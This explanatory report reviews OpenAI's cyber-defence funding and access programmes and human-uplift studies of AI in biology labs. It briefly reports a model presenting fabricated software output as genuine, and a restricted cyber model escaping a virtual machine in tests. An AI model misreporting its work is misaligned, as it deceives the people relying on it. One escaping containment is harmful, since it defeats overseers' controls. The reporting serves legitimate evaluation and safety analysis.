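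Axios, in *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), described this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them. OpenAI also presented it as a matter of fairness. It did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and it wanted clear, objective criteria that it could apply automatically. But it began with a limited group of security vendors, organisations and researchers that it had vetted itself. Objective criteria can establish that someone has a passport and works for a security company, but OpenAI still has to judge whether a particular team should have a model that writes attacks more freely.

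OpenAI also warned that it might limit access to the permissive models for customers with "zero data retention", an arrangement under which it does not keep their prompts or the model's answers. It has a good reason, since it needs records to investigate misuse. But records of a defender's work may include unfixed flaws, and some organisations will not want another company to hold them.

### What the $10 million produced

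On April 16 OpenAI named the first four recipients of the new credits. Socket and Semgrep protect software supply chains, the components from many sources that go into a finished program. Calif and Trail of Bits combine experts with AI models to find flaws. All four are companies, whereas five of the eight grantees that OpenAI named in 2024 were university laboratories. The difference follows from a change in the selection rule. In 2023 OpenAI favoured applicants with a plan for sharing their work, but for the new credits it wanted teams with a record of finding and fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure.

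OpenAI separately listed 17 large organisations as participants in Trusted Access but did not describe them as grantees. They included banks such as JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs, the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, and the chip designer Nvidia. OpenAI also gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), so they could test the model's capabilities and safeguards. The announcement contained no results from any of these organisations. In February, OpenAI had reported that CAISI used GPT-5.3-Codex to find new bugs in open and closed software, and that the model was still making progress after tens of hours of analysis.

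The fullest results so far come from Trail of Bits. In June, the company and OpenAI started Patch the Planet, in which security engineers use OpenAI's models to help the volunteers and small teams who maintain open-source software. Calif and HackerOne, which handles reports of security flaws, also take part. The first round included the programming language Python and cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data. Trail of Bits counted 64 proposed code changes and 51 filed issues across 19 projects in the first week (*Introducing Patch the Planet*, 2026).

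By early November the company's public tracker, on a page headed *From the maintainers*, covered 72 codebases:

| Stage | Number | Share of issues found |
|---|---|---|
| Issues found | 2,055 | 100% |
| Issues awaiting a patch | 1,376 | 67% |
| Patches written | 679 | 33% |
| Patches that maintainers had accepted | 472 | 23% |

The 472 accepted patches benefit the public, because anyone who uses the software gets them free, but the backlog is also large. OpenAI's *Daybreak* page gave a slightly earlier count of 1,885 issues, 661 patches written and 458 accepted. If both counts were made the same way, the teams found 170 more issues between the two counts but wrote only 18 more patches.

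Human labour seems to be the constraint. In *Patch the Planet* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its models produce many false positives, so Trail of Bits engineers check every issue by hand, remove duplicates and reassess each flaw's severity before a maintainer sees it. The maintainers quoted on the tracker page value this highly. One rated the reports above all others received that year, and said they included nine new vulnerabilities in four days in a project that had had a security audit the year before. Trail of Bits chose which comments to publish, but several of them contrast these reports with other AI-generated ones. Techzine described maintainers as inundated with mostly useless AI fixes, and Patch the Planet as an attempt to put a "positive spin" on AI's effect on open-source security.

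Trail of Bits has published methods as well as fixes. Its engineers used GPT-5.5-Cyber, a later restricted model, to set up a laboratory for fuzzing, which means feeding a program large numbers of odd inputs to see what breaks. The setup took less than a day, and the company estimates that it would normally take several weeks. Another system uses old, publicly known flaws to search other software for similar ones. The company also asked GPT-5.6-Cyber to escape from a virtual machine, a sealed software environment that developers often use to contain AI agents, and the model succeeded three times.

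Calif used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to find several flaws in the FreeBSD operating system that let an ordinary user take control of a machine, and confirmed them with working attacks. Socket and Semgrep do not appear to have published comparable accounts of how they used their credits.

### From Astra to the $1 billion pledge

On August 7, OpenAI published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The night before, it had concluded from a few days of preliminary tests and expert opinion that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an upcoming model. This was a precaution, as in February, but Critical is the highest threshold in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security rules, extended its monitoring, and said it would ask government agencies and selected AI safety organisations to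 test the model.

OpenAI had stronger evidence by September 1, when it rated Astra Critical instead of saying it could not rule that rating out. In expert-led tests, the model had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the underlying computer. OpenAI decided to release Astra to the public but limit its most advanced cyber abilities, first to a small group of testers and then to approved defenders. It expected its safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including defensive work. Axios, in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), pointed out that agencies and businesses would lose some help in repairing their systems as AI-driven attacks grew.

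By then OpenAI ran its work with defenders as Daybreak, a programme launched in May (its biological counterpart is Rosalind Biodefense). Since August, Daybreak has had two tiers. Blue gives approved organisations OpenAI's main models for common defensive work. Red gives them the specialised cyber models for more sensitive jobs, such as proving that a flaw is exploitable.

On September 3, the day it released Astra, OpenAI pledged $1 billion in subsidised Daybreak access, training, technical support and partnerships. In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), it set a target for defenders to use this up within six months. The offer is for organisations that protect essential services or shared software with little money or staff:

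- water, wastewater and electricity operators
- state and local governments
- community and regional banks
- nonprofits and open-source maintainers

OpenAI began with the United States and planned to extend the offer to partner countries within weeks. To train public-sector and water-system defenders, it also started a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which helps thousands of American public bodies deal with cyber threats. Earlier, after attacks on American water systems, OpenAI had offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free credits, access and technical help.

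### Take-up by December 2026

OpenAI does not appear to have disclosed how much of the $1 billion defenders have used. When it made the pledge, 2,000 organisations and workspaces already had approval for Daybreak, so that figure doesn't measure the effect of the subsidy. Later evidence comes mostly from governments. *'Ukraine is already on the front line'* (Stan, 2026) reported that OpenAI opened Daybreak to Ukraine on September 23 to protect civilian infrastructure. French, German and Polish agencies also have access.

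The largest usage figure is for NATO, whose Communications and Information Agency gives the alliance's core institutions access to OpenAI's cyber models. In *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, published on November 17, OpenAI put monthly use at up to 300 billion tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. "Up to" means this was the busiest month, and EconoTimes noted in *OpenAI says NATO uses AI tools to help defend allied networks* (2026) that OpenAI did not specify the period. It is also unclear whether NATO pays full price, or whether any of its use counts towards the pledge.

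The pledge comes to about $167 million a month over six months. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, NATO's busiest month would cost $3 million. OpenAI would need more than 50 users of that size to reach its target through model use alone, and a small water company would use far less than NATO. Training and support could account for part of the sum, but OpenAI has not said how much.

Zorz (2026) reported in *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens* that ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, used OpenAI's models to find four flaws in software that EU institutions use, all of which now have fixes. ENISA and a partner agency also reviewed 27 software projects with models from several companies. Maintainers assessed 88 of the possible flaws and confirmed 95 percent of them. That is a very low rate of false alarms, but it excludes flaws that maintainers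 had not assessed and is only partly due to OpenAI's models. Poland's cyber response team used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in the operating system of MikroTik's network equipment. The team checked the flaws on real devices and confirmed that the manufacturer's fixes stopped the attacks it had seen.

In November OpenAI introduced its newest specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, which it trained to stay within the limits a researcher sets, and offered it first to a small number of approved customers, according to Shao (2026) in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*.

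### What the three sums consist of

OpenAI's commitments grew a thousandfold between 2023 and 2026, at least in headline dollars, but the three figures measure different things.

| | $1 million, June 2023 | $10 million, February 2026 | $1 billion, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Cash, API credits or an equivalent | API credits | Subsidised access, training, technical support and partnerships |
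| Likely basis of value | Face value for cash, list price for credits | List price | Unclear; probably list price for access |
| Main recipients | Researchers and toolmakers | Teams with a record of fixing flaws | Essential services and others with few resources |
| Main purpose | Research and prototypes | Finding and fixing flaws | Deployment |
| Can it pay a researcher's salary? | Yes, if in cash | No | Not directly |

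A cash grant costs OpenAI its full amount, while a credit costs it only the computing used, plus the revenue from any sale it would otherwise have made. If a dollar of use at list price cost 40 cents to provide, $1 billion of use would cost $400 million. The real ratio is not public. Computing capacity is scarce, so the cost is not trivial, but it is probably well below the headline figure.

OpenAI's wording allows for a partial discount, with the user paying the rest. The September announcement promised subsidised access, training and support, and the *Daybreak* page later advertised "$1 billion in Daybreak credits". Infosecurity Magazine reported in *OpenAI Pledges $1bn to Bring its AI Cybersecurity Tools to Essential Services* that OpenAI had pledged to "spend" the money, which is more than OpenAI had promised.

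Another OpenAI offer shows how much list prices can overstate what an offer is worth. A week after the pledge, in *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI waived a licence fee of $15 per user per month for American government bodies until the end of 2028. About 23 million public employees are eligible. If all of them took a licence for the full 27 months, the waived fees would come to $9.3 billion. Few people would value the offer that highly, because most of those employees would never have bought a licence.

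The change of purpose matters as much as the accounting. Patch the Planet shows that credits can lead to useful public results when a skilled team does the checking. OpenAI now counts $17 million in "API credits and direct support" for open-source security. Some of the direct support may be cash, but OpenAI gives no breakdown. The $1 billion pledge includes no request that recipients publish what they learn. That is reasonable for a water company, but it means the largest of the three commitments may add the least to public research.

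### The case for equipping defenders first

OpenAI claims that attackers will get these capabilities whatever it does. In an action plan in April, it argued that criminal groups will use any tools they can find, so the best response is to equip defenders faster than attackers can adapt. Sasha Baker, its head of national security policy, told Help Net Security that even mid-tier AI models give malicious groups a meaningful advantage (*Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says*). If so, withholding the best models from defenders does little to stop attacks and slows repairs.

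There is good evidence that finding a flaw first can help. OpenAI's safety testers used GPT-5.5 to find a flaw in the Firefox browser, and Mozilla fixed it two days before a public hacking contest. Five of the six teams that had planned to attack Firefox withdrew, and nobody succeeded in attacking it. OpenAI's researchers also found three flaws in Chrome early enough for Google to fix them within days of their introduction, so attackers had little time to use them.

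Most organisations in the $1 billion programme lack the large, well-funded security teams that both browsers have, and they may run equipment that they cannot easily update or switch off. Axios observed in *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* that many also need more workers who understand the physical systems they are defending. Two-thirds of Patch the Planet's issues have no patch, which suggests that even software projects with expert help struggle to keep up. Unfixed flaws are a risk if someone steals the list or finds them independently. The training and technical support in OpenAI's pledge are therefore at least as important as the access, although access is easier to supply in billion-dollar amounts.

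An open letter of August 27, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, gave the argument wider backing. By OpenAI's count, more than 150 organisations supported the letter. The signatories included Calif, Socket and Trail of Bits, which had all received OpenAI's credits, but also Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, which has favoured tighter limits on access. The two companies disagree more about how many people should have the strongest tools than about whether defenders should get them early.

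### Dependence and marketing

Defenders who use Daybreak rely on OpenAI, which sets the tiers, the prices and the line between permitted and forbidden work. It can tighten all of them when it is alarmed by a new model, as it did with Astra. OpenAI decides which defenders get what by assessing its models' capabilities, and those assessments can be wrong. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, conceded that the company had underestimated its models' real-world cyber capabilities.

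Defenders can also become dependent on OpenAI without choosing to. OpenAI has put its cyber models into other companies' security products through a programme it described in *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026). By September, partners were offering more than 35 such products and services. A bank, for example, could come to rely on OpenAI through its existing security supplier.

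Large customers have ways to protect themselves against dependence. ENISA used models from several companies for its review. NATO's agency wants to use what it learns about costs to "evaluate competing solutions", its general manager said in the statement that Zorz quoted. A town government with one part-time technician can't realistically run such a comparison, so the worry about dependence is greatest for the organisations that the $1 billion is meant to help.

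OpenAI had an obvious commercial motive. Tech Edition reported in *OpenAI launches Daybreak cybersecurity initiative to rival Anthropic's Project Glasswing* that many people saw Daybreak as a reply to Glasswing, through which Anthropic had given selected security researchers its own restricted model. OpenAI announced its $1 billion on the day it released Astra, at a summit for 300 security leaders at its headquarters. The government agreement a week later resembles an ordinary sales strategy. It offers free licences, half-price usage and half-price Daybreak Blue, while Red, the tier with the specialised models, stays at the standard commercial price.

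A commercial motive doesn't make the patches worse, and small water companies and volunteer maintainers are unlikely to become profitable customers. The subsidy looks most like marketing when it goes to governments and banks, which can pay later and would find it costly to switch. Patch the Planet looks least like marketing, because its fixes reach everyone who uses the software and Trail of Bits publishes the counts, including unflattering ones. OpenAI has published no similar tracker for the $1 billion. Its six-month target runs to early March 2027, and it does not appear to have said what frontline defenders will pay after that.

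## What did the Los Alamos laboratory study set out to measure, and what is known of its results?

In biology, OpenAI needed outsiders mainly to find out whether a chatbot helps novices do laboratory work. In July 2024, OpenAI and Los Alamos National Laboratory announced that they would test this by observing people doing harmless laboratory tasks. In the results, published in December 2025, five people with ChatGPT did slightly better than five without it, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

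### The written test that came first

OpenAI had started by testing written answers. In *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (January 2024), it tested whether GPT-4 helped 100 people gain the knowledge needed to create a biological threat. Half were biologists with doctorates and professional lab experience, and half were students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly gave half of each group the internet alone and the other half the internet plus GPT-4, making four groups of 25. The biologists used a version of GPT-4 that answers dangerous questions without refusing. The students used the public version and spent some of their time trying to get around its refusals.

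Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote five tasks, one for each stage in OpenAI's description of how a biological weapon is made. Each task involved a different agent, so that nobody could assemble the answers into a working plan. Graders scored the answers from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation, without knowing which tools each person had used. OpenAI also recorded how long each task took and how hard people found it.

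GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Completeness rose by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. The model did not save time, and innovation scores were low with or without it.

OpenAI described the result as "at most a mild uplift" and found no statistically significant difference. Whether a difference counts as significant depends partly on how many comparisons are made. Five measures, five tasks and two kinds of participant make 50 possible comparisons, and a few of those will look significant by chance. OpenAI therefore used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual cut-off of 0.05 by the number of comparisons. For 50 comparisons, the cut-off would be 0.001. OpenAI said in a footnote that the gain in total accuracy would have been significant if it had been the only comparison tested.

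Scientists use such corrections to avoid reporting effects that aren't real. OpenAI pointed out that a safety test has the opposite priority, because a missed danger may do far more harm than a false alarm. OpenAI had no good alternative to the corrections, and did not know how large a gain in accuracy would be dangerous.

Even a large gain would have provided little evidence about bench skill. Participants' search histories showed that step-by-step methods for some dangerous agents were easier to find online than OpenAI had expected. Yet bioterrorism is rare, which suggested to OpenAI that the main obstacles are access to a laboratory and the expertise to work in one. The graders may also have given higher completeness scores to longer answers, because language models write at length and people who search the web don't always record every detail they find.

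### The plan of July 2024

The Los Alamos study was meant to fill this gap by testing GPT-4o, which could take in images and speech as well as text, in a wet lab, where people handle biological samples (OpenAI, 2024). A person unsure of the equipment could point a camera at it and ask for help. The tasks might include transformation (putting foreign genetic material into an organism), cell culture (growing cells outside the body) and cell separation. All would be safe stand-ins for more worrying work. The researchers would measure how much GPT-4o helped people complete the tasks and do so accurately.

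The two partners described the participants differently. OpenAI said it would test both experts and novices. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) mentioned only experts, although it said in the same announcement that nobody had assessed whether such models lower the barrier for non-experts. The difference matters because OpenAI's High threshold is about novices, while a trial with experts would mainly test whether GPT-4o is useful to working scientists.

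The partners seem to have wanted to learn both how scientists would use the model and what new risks it might bring. Tejal Patwardhan, a technical lead on OpenAI's preparedness team, was excited about a setting "where scientists would actually use this model", according to Axios' *OpenAI partners with Los Alamos to study AI in the lab* (2024). Nick Generous of Los Alamos talked about finding and reducing any new risks. One of the laboratory's reasons for taking part was a White House executive order that gave the national laboratories a role in evaluating AI.

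In GPT-4o's system card, OpenAI rated the model's biological risk as low, the bottom grade of the 2023 framework. It made that rating before it had results from the laboratory test. The evidence included another written test, in which experts and novices worked with the internet, the public GPT-4o or a version that answered dangerous questions directly. OpenAI was still developing the laboratory test when it released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, later in 2024.

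### Ten volunteers and a three-day task

The finished study was smaller than the announcement had suggested, and it tested something different from what was announced. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) call it a pilot in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*.

| | Plan, July 2024 | Study as published, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4o with vision and voice | ChatGPT o1, using text |
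| Participants | Experts and novices, or experts only | Ten novices |
| Task | Several standard procedures, not yet fixed | One three-day procedure |
| Outcome | Completion and accuracy | Passing each day's stage; confirmation of the product |

The volunteers were Los Alamos employees who had never worked in a wet lab. The researchers randomly assigned five of them to use only the internet and five to use the internet and o1, and encouraged the o1 group to use its "deep research" mode. Each person had two attempts to get a common laboratory bacterium to make proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin. The task was harmless but required skills that could also help someone with bad intentions.

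| Number who succeeded | Internet only | Internet and ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| First stage, first attempt | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| All three stages, first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| All three stages, within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Product confirmed by laboratory analysis | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The first attempts favour ChatGPT most. They are also the fairest comparison, because people who failed got brief guidance from an expert before trying again. But only four people finished on their first attempt. If ChatGPT made no difference and the same four would have finished in either group, random assignment would still have put at least three of them in the ChatGPT group 26 percent of the time. Only five people made a confirmed product, and chance alone would put most of them in the ChatGPT group half the time.

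With five in each group, ChatGPT users would have needed at least four more successes than internet users to pass a conventional significance test, even a one-sided test for improvement. Romero-Severson and colleagues correctly say that their results are consistent with uplift, but the results are about as consistent with no uplift.

The task also turned out to be too easy. If most people can finish it without AI, there is little room for AI to improve on that. It is hard to judge how easy the task was, though, because the team also gave expert help to volunteers who got stuck, which may explain some of the internet group's success. For future studies, the researchers suggest adding obstacles such as a time limit to a realistic task, which they think would be more practical than searching for a task of exactly the right difficulty.

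### The red button

The most useful findings came from watching people work, and several explain why the researchers abandoned the original plan. In early sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT with video, sound and text. They found the interface distracting and fell back on text, although the team had expected untrained people to prefer spoken and visual help. Some disliked the voice, some thought the model interrupted too often, and some struggled to aim the camera at their work.

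The model also gave confident but incorrect instructions for some equipment. Its instructions often included pressing a red button on machines that had none, so the researchers named this the "red-button" problem. Switching to o1 seemed to solve it, but volunteers then complained that the answers were so long and detailed that reading them slowed the experiment.

Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest that if novices depend on a model for help with specific machines, a developer could train the model to refuse such help as a safeguard. This would greatly hinder legitimate users, since every new student has to learn to use the same machines.

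They also argue that uplift studies should focus on describing where and why people fail instead of seeking statistical significance. They think people vary too much for that, and that a study takes weeks or months, which is too long for any developer to repeat it for each new model. They would prefer a few large studies, perhaps run by a consortium, from which researchers could build cheaper automated tests.

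Their case for description is good, but their advice on sample size is weaker. They suggest setting the group size at about one divided by the chance that an attacker gives up after a failure. If that chance is 1 percent, the group should have about 100 people, which they consider enough to catch a success that happens 1 percent of the time. But a group of 100 would still miss such a success 37 percent of the time. Researchers also can't use the rule to work out how many people they need to compare AI with the internet, a comparison that regulators and companies need if they want to know whether a model crosses a threshold.

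### Who paid, and what OpenAI made of it

Los Alamos, a publicly funded laboratory, paid for the research from its internal research and development fund and a fellowship. It also supplied the researchers, the bench space and the volunteers. OpenAI provided the models, and the researchers thank two of its staff for technical help. The paper mentions no money from OpenAI, so the company contributed little else.

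OpenAI has made little public use of the work. *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (June 2025) has one sentence on it, which mentions studying "AI's role in wet lab settings" and gives no results. OpenAI also said there that it was investing in further laboratory studies of novices, but it does not appear to have published any of them or its own account of the Los Alamos results.

The laboratory first described the study publicly on July 2, 2025. *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025) said the findings show ways AI can improve novices' skills, for good or ill, but did not give the number of volunteers or their scores. The paper that followed five months later was more careful. By then, o1 was a year old and OpenAI had released GPT-5.

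### A trial with 153 novices

A much larger trial has since come closer to answering the original question. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people around Boston with at most two weeks' hands-on experience of the relevant techniques. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the volunteers attended up to 39 four-hour sessions at a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject.

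Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the trial with funding from the Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. OpenAI founded the Forum, an industry body, with Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, so it supported the trial indirectly. OpenAI staff also helped with design and operations. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication, which gave the industry some influence. But the researchers had registered their main outcome in advance, so no one could replace it with a more favourable one unnoticed.

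The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus AI models with their safety filters switched off. They blocked AI tools for the first group, including the AI summaries in search results. The comparison is therefore close to the one in OpenAI's framework, which compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before being assigned to a group.

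The volunteers then had five tasks and almost no instructions, so they had to work out which methods and materials to use. They could try as often as they liked. The assessors did not know who had used AI. The primary outcome was success in all three "core" tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA that bacteria can copy) and production of a harmless virus. Together these stand in for the skills needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. Success in single tasks was a secondary outcome. The percentages below combine the paper's figures with those in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*.

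| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and AI | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks (primary outcome) | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.76 |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% | 0.06 |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | 0.75 |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 0.19 |
| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% | 0.29 |
| Pipetting (warm-up task) | 78% | 82% | 0.33 |

A p-value here is the chance of seeing an advantage for AI at least this large if AI made no difference. None of the p-values is below the usual threshold of 0.05. The primary result is based on nine people, five in the internet group and four in the AI group.

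AI helped most with cell culture. The AI group succeeded about six days earlier on average. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80 percent of those with AI succeeded, compared with 63 percent of those without it, a significant difference. That comparison excludes dropouts, so it is less reliable than the one in the table.

The AI group also got further through the tasks they did not finish, with a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. This could matter outside the trial, since a determined person would not have to stop after eight weeks.

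### How large an effect could the trial have missed?

Based on pilot work, Hong and colleagues expected 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group to complete the core tasks. They calculated that about 75 people per group would give the trial 90 percent statistical power, meaning a 90 percent chance of detecting a difference of that size if it existed, but the tasks proved much harder than expected.

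In a trial with 76 people in each group and a true success rate of 5 percent without AI, about four people in the internet group will succeed. If exactly four do, the AI group needs at least 12 successes, or 16 percent, to reach significance on the test that Hong and colleagues used. If the true rate with AI were 16 percent, the AI group would still fall short of 12 about half the time. For the trial to detect the effect more than four times in five, the true rate with AI has to be about 20 percent, quadruple the rate without it. If AI doubled the rate to 10 percent, the trial would detect the effect only about one time in five.

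The paper's own calculation, which starts from the observed success rate of 6.6 percent, is a little more favourable. It gives a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would raise the success rate to about 12 percent. The trial would therefore probably have missed an increase that would be serious for public safety.

After seeing how few people finished, the researchers fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. They estimated that AI makes success in a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent probability that the true figure is between 0.74 and 2.62. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence against a very large effect from these models, but poor evidence against a moderate one. Hong and colleagues call the likely effect modest. OpenAI's framework gives no number for "meaningful" help, so it's unclear whether a factor of 1.4 or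 2.6 would reach the High threshold.

The trial may also understate or overstate the danger for reasons unrelated to its size. The volunteers had an easier task than an attacker would, because the researchers supplied a working laboratory and the materials, and the volunteers did not have to combine the tasks into one project. But many of the volunteers had less technical background than novices as OpenAI defines them.

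### Clumsy hands or bad advice?

People who study biological weapons often stress tacit knowledge, the practical skill that is learned by doing and hard to put into words. If lacking it were the main barrier, better chatbots would give novices only limited help. Some of Hong and colleagues' findings fit this view. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. People who used AI more did no better at cell culture than those who used it less, and the AI group's confidence in its tools fell over the eight weeks.

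Other evidence suggests that the models' mistakes held volunteers back. Cell culture depends heavily on practical skill, yet more than half the internet group managed it, and it was where AI helped most. AI was no help with molecular cloning, where volunteers needed the right sequences and materials and the models often got these wrong. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues reviewed the volunteers' conversations in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice, and that 2026 models do better on the same kind of question. Wrong advice is therefore a much less durable barrier than a lack of manual skill.

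The volunteers began the trial with Anthropic's Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI models such as o3 and GPT-4.5. GPT-5 became available about two weeks before it ended. All of these models are now more than a year old and several generations behind, so the trial cannot show what a novice could do with Astra.

Written tests show much larger effects. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares human studies of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear uplift. In one of those studies, 57 novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on biology problems as those without it. The volunteers worked only on a computer. It is unknown how much of such a gain would carry over to laboratory work in 2026, because nobody appears to have published a trial like Active Site's with this year's models.

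Developers continue to rely on small written studies. Reflection, an American AI company, tested its Beam model on novices who had to write a plan for making a virus. It reported in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that the result was not statistically significant and that its wet-lab trials were at an early stage. Reflection compared Beam with another company's model, Kimi K3, rather than with the internet. This comparison can show whether releasing Beam adds to the existing danger, but not whether Beam would reach OpenAI's High threshold, because Kimi K3 may already be much more capable than the tools of 2021.

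### GPT-5 as the scientist

OpenAI's next published wet-lab evaluation, described in *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025), tested whether GPT-5 could improve a standard molecular cloning method. OpenAI worked with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, and the evaluation involved no novices. GPT-5 proposed changes, scientists carried them out and sent back the data, and GPT-5 used the data to propose more. The prompts were fixed in advance, and the scientists added no ideas of their own.

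From the same amount of DNA, the best method produced 79 times as many correct copies as the starting method. Most of the gain came from a simple change that improved one stage 36-fold. The more inventive change, which OpenAI considers a new mechanism, improved another stage 2.6-fold. Many of the early gains shrank when the team repeated the experiments, as often happens when researchers measure many options once and pick the best. The 79-fold figure comes from three repeat experiments, so it is more reliable, but OpenAI notes that it applies to this particular set-up. OpenAI doesn't expect the inventive change to replace the simpler standard method for most purposes.

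This experiment tested the model's scientific reasoning, whereas the Los Alamos and Active Site studies tested how much the model helps a person. The contrast is sharpest in cloning, where Active Site's novices did no better with AI, while GPT-5 started with a working method and had professionals to carry it out. No human experts were given the same number of attempts for comparison, so the 79-fold gain does not show that GPT-5 is a better biologist than the people running its experiments.

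The evaluation therefore provides little evidence about the High threshold. It is more relevant to the Critical threshold, which covers experts' work on new threats and work that a model completes without people. Red Queen Bio and another company, Robot on Rails, also built a robot that followed written instructions for the cloning task. The robot achieved 89 percent of the improvement that human scientists got from one of GPT-5's early proposals, although it produced about a tenth as many colonies of bacteria. On this evidence, GPT-5 was still far from Critical, since the task was harmless and narrowly defined and people did most of the physical work.

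OpenAI later introduced BioBasicsBench, an automated test of lab work, in *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026). It has 100 routine tasks in which AI agents interpret raw experimental data. Tests like this can be repeated for every model, which the Los Alamos team thought impossible for trials with people. The team had wanted such tests to be based on large studies of where novices go wrong. BioBasicsBench tests agents on their own, so a high score doesn't show whether a novice could follow the model's advice or would notice when it was wrong.

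## Why did OpenAI treat its 2025 models as highly capable in biology without proof?

On July 17, 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can search the web, operate websites and run code for a user. It was the first model OpenAI treated as having High capability in biology and chemistry. But OpenAI wrote in the model's safety document, the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

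OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High because it thought that several improvements, each of which might look minor, could together carry a model over the threshold. Its earlier models were already "on the cusp" of High, and ChatGPT agent was a little better than they were.

GPT-5 followed on August 7, and OpenAI treated its reasoning version as High too, again without definitive evidence. OpenAI had treated ChatGPT agent as High to guard against a danger that might already exist, but its main reason for GPT-5 was different. In the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the model was still on the cusp of High capability, and that it was applying the label mainly to prepare the organisation for later and perhaps more capable updates.

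### The test scores

OpenAI ran most of its biology tests on a "helpful-only" version of ChatGPT agent, which does not refuse dangerous requests. It compared the results with those of o3, its previous leading reasoning model.

| Test | What it measures | ChatGPT agent | Compared with o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long written answers on biological threats | Whether the model can gather sensitive information on all five stages of making a weapon | Above 20% at every stage | o3 with web access was also above 20% |
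| 350 virology questions, some with images | Working out why an experiment failed | Above the average human score of 40% | No higher |
| 108 questions on published lab methods | Spotting and fixing serious errors | Below the median scientist with a PhD (42%) | Higher |
| Multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge | Things people usually learn from colleagues or by trying | Above 63%, a score that only the top fifth of PhD experts beat; below the experts' consensus score of 80% | o3 was in the same range |

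These scores are a weak basis for a new classification, because GPT-4o also beat the human average in virology, and OpenAI had rated its biological risk as low in 2024. In OpenAI's judgment, a model could evidently do better than most specialists on a written virology test without coming near the threshold.

Web access makes the scores harder to interpret, because a model that can search may find a test's answers online. In OpenAI's earlier testing, o3 scored 43 percent on the questions about published methods, one point above the median scientist, but its score fell after OpenAI did more to keep leaked answers out of the test. Answers found online are weaker evidence of uplift because a novice could have looked them up too, although a novice with bad intentions would not care whether the model had looked up an answer or reasoned its way to it.

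For GPT-5, OpenAI added a test that avoids this problem. Scientists wrote down 52 procedures they had used in their own laboratories and changed any that came from publications. They wrote three questions about each procedure, describing a realistic mistake and the failed result. GPT-5 scored highest of OpenAI's models, but only one percentage point above o3. o3 was still the best on the tacit-knowledge questions.

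### What outside experts found

Eight people from SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, tried the helpful-only version of ChatGPT agent. They judged it about as capable as o3 on most tasks but better on those that require finding and combining many sources. It answered four of ten very hard questions of this kind correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. But the sample was very small, and SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually gets wrong, which favours any newer model. ChatGPT agent also failed the virology questions that o3 could not answer.

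Two SecureBio virologists also spent about ten hours questioning the model. They found that it was better than earlier models at locating obscure publications and could handle background, experimental design and practical advice in one long request. SecureBio thought that abilities like these would be new and useful to a malicious actor. But the model was not reliable. When it could not run a piece of protein-design software, it wrote its own substitute and presented the output as genuine, which an expert might catch but a novice probably would not.

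Experts at Signature Science, a company that works on national security and the life sciences, assessed the model against the Critical threshold by testing whether it could help design new biological threats. They rated none of the conversations as Critical, because the model summarised the published literature well but added little to it.

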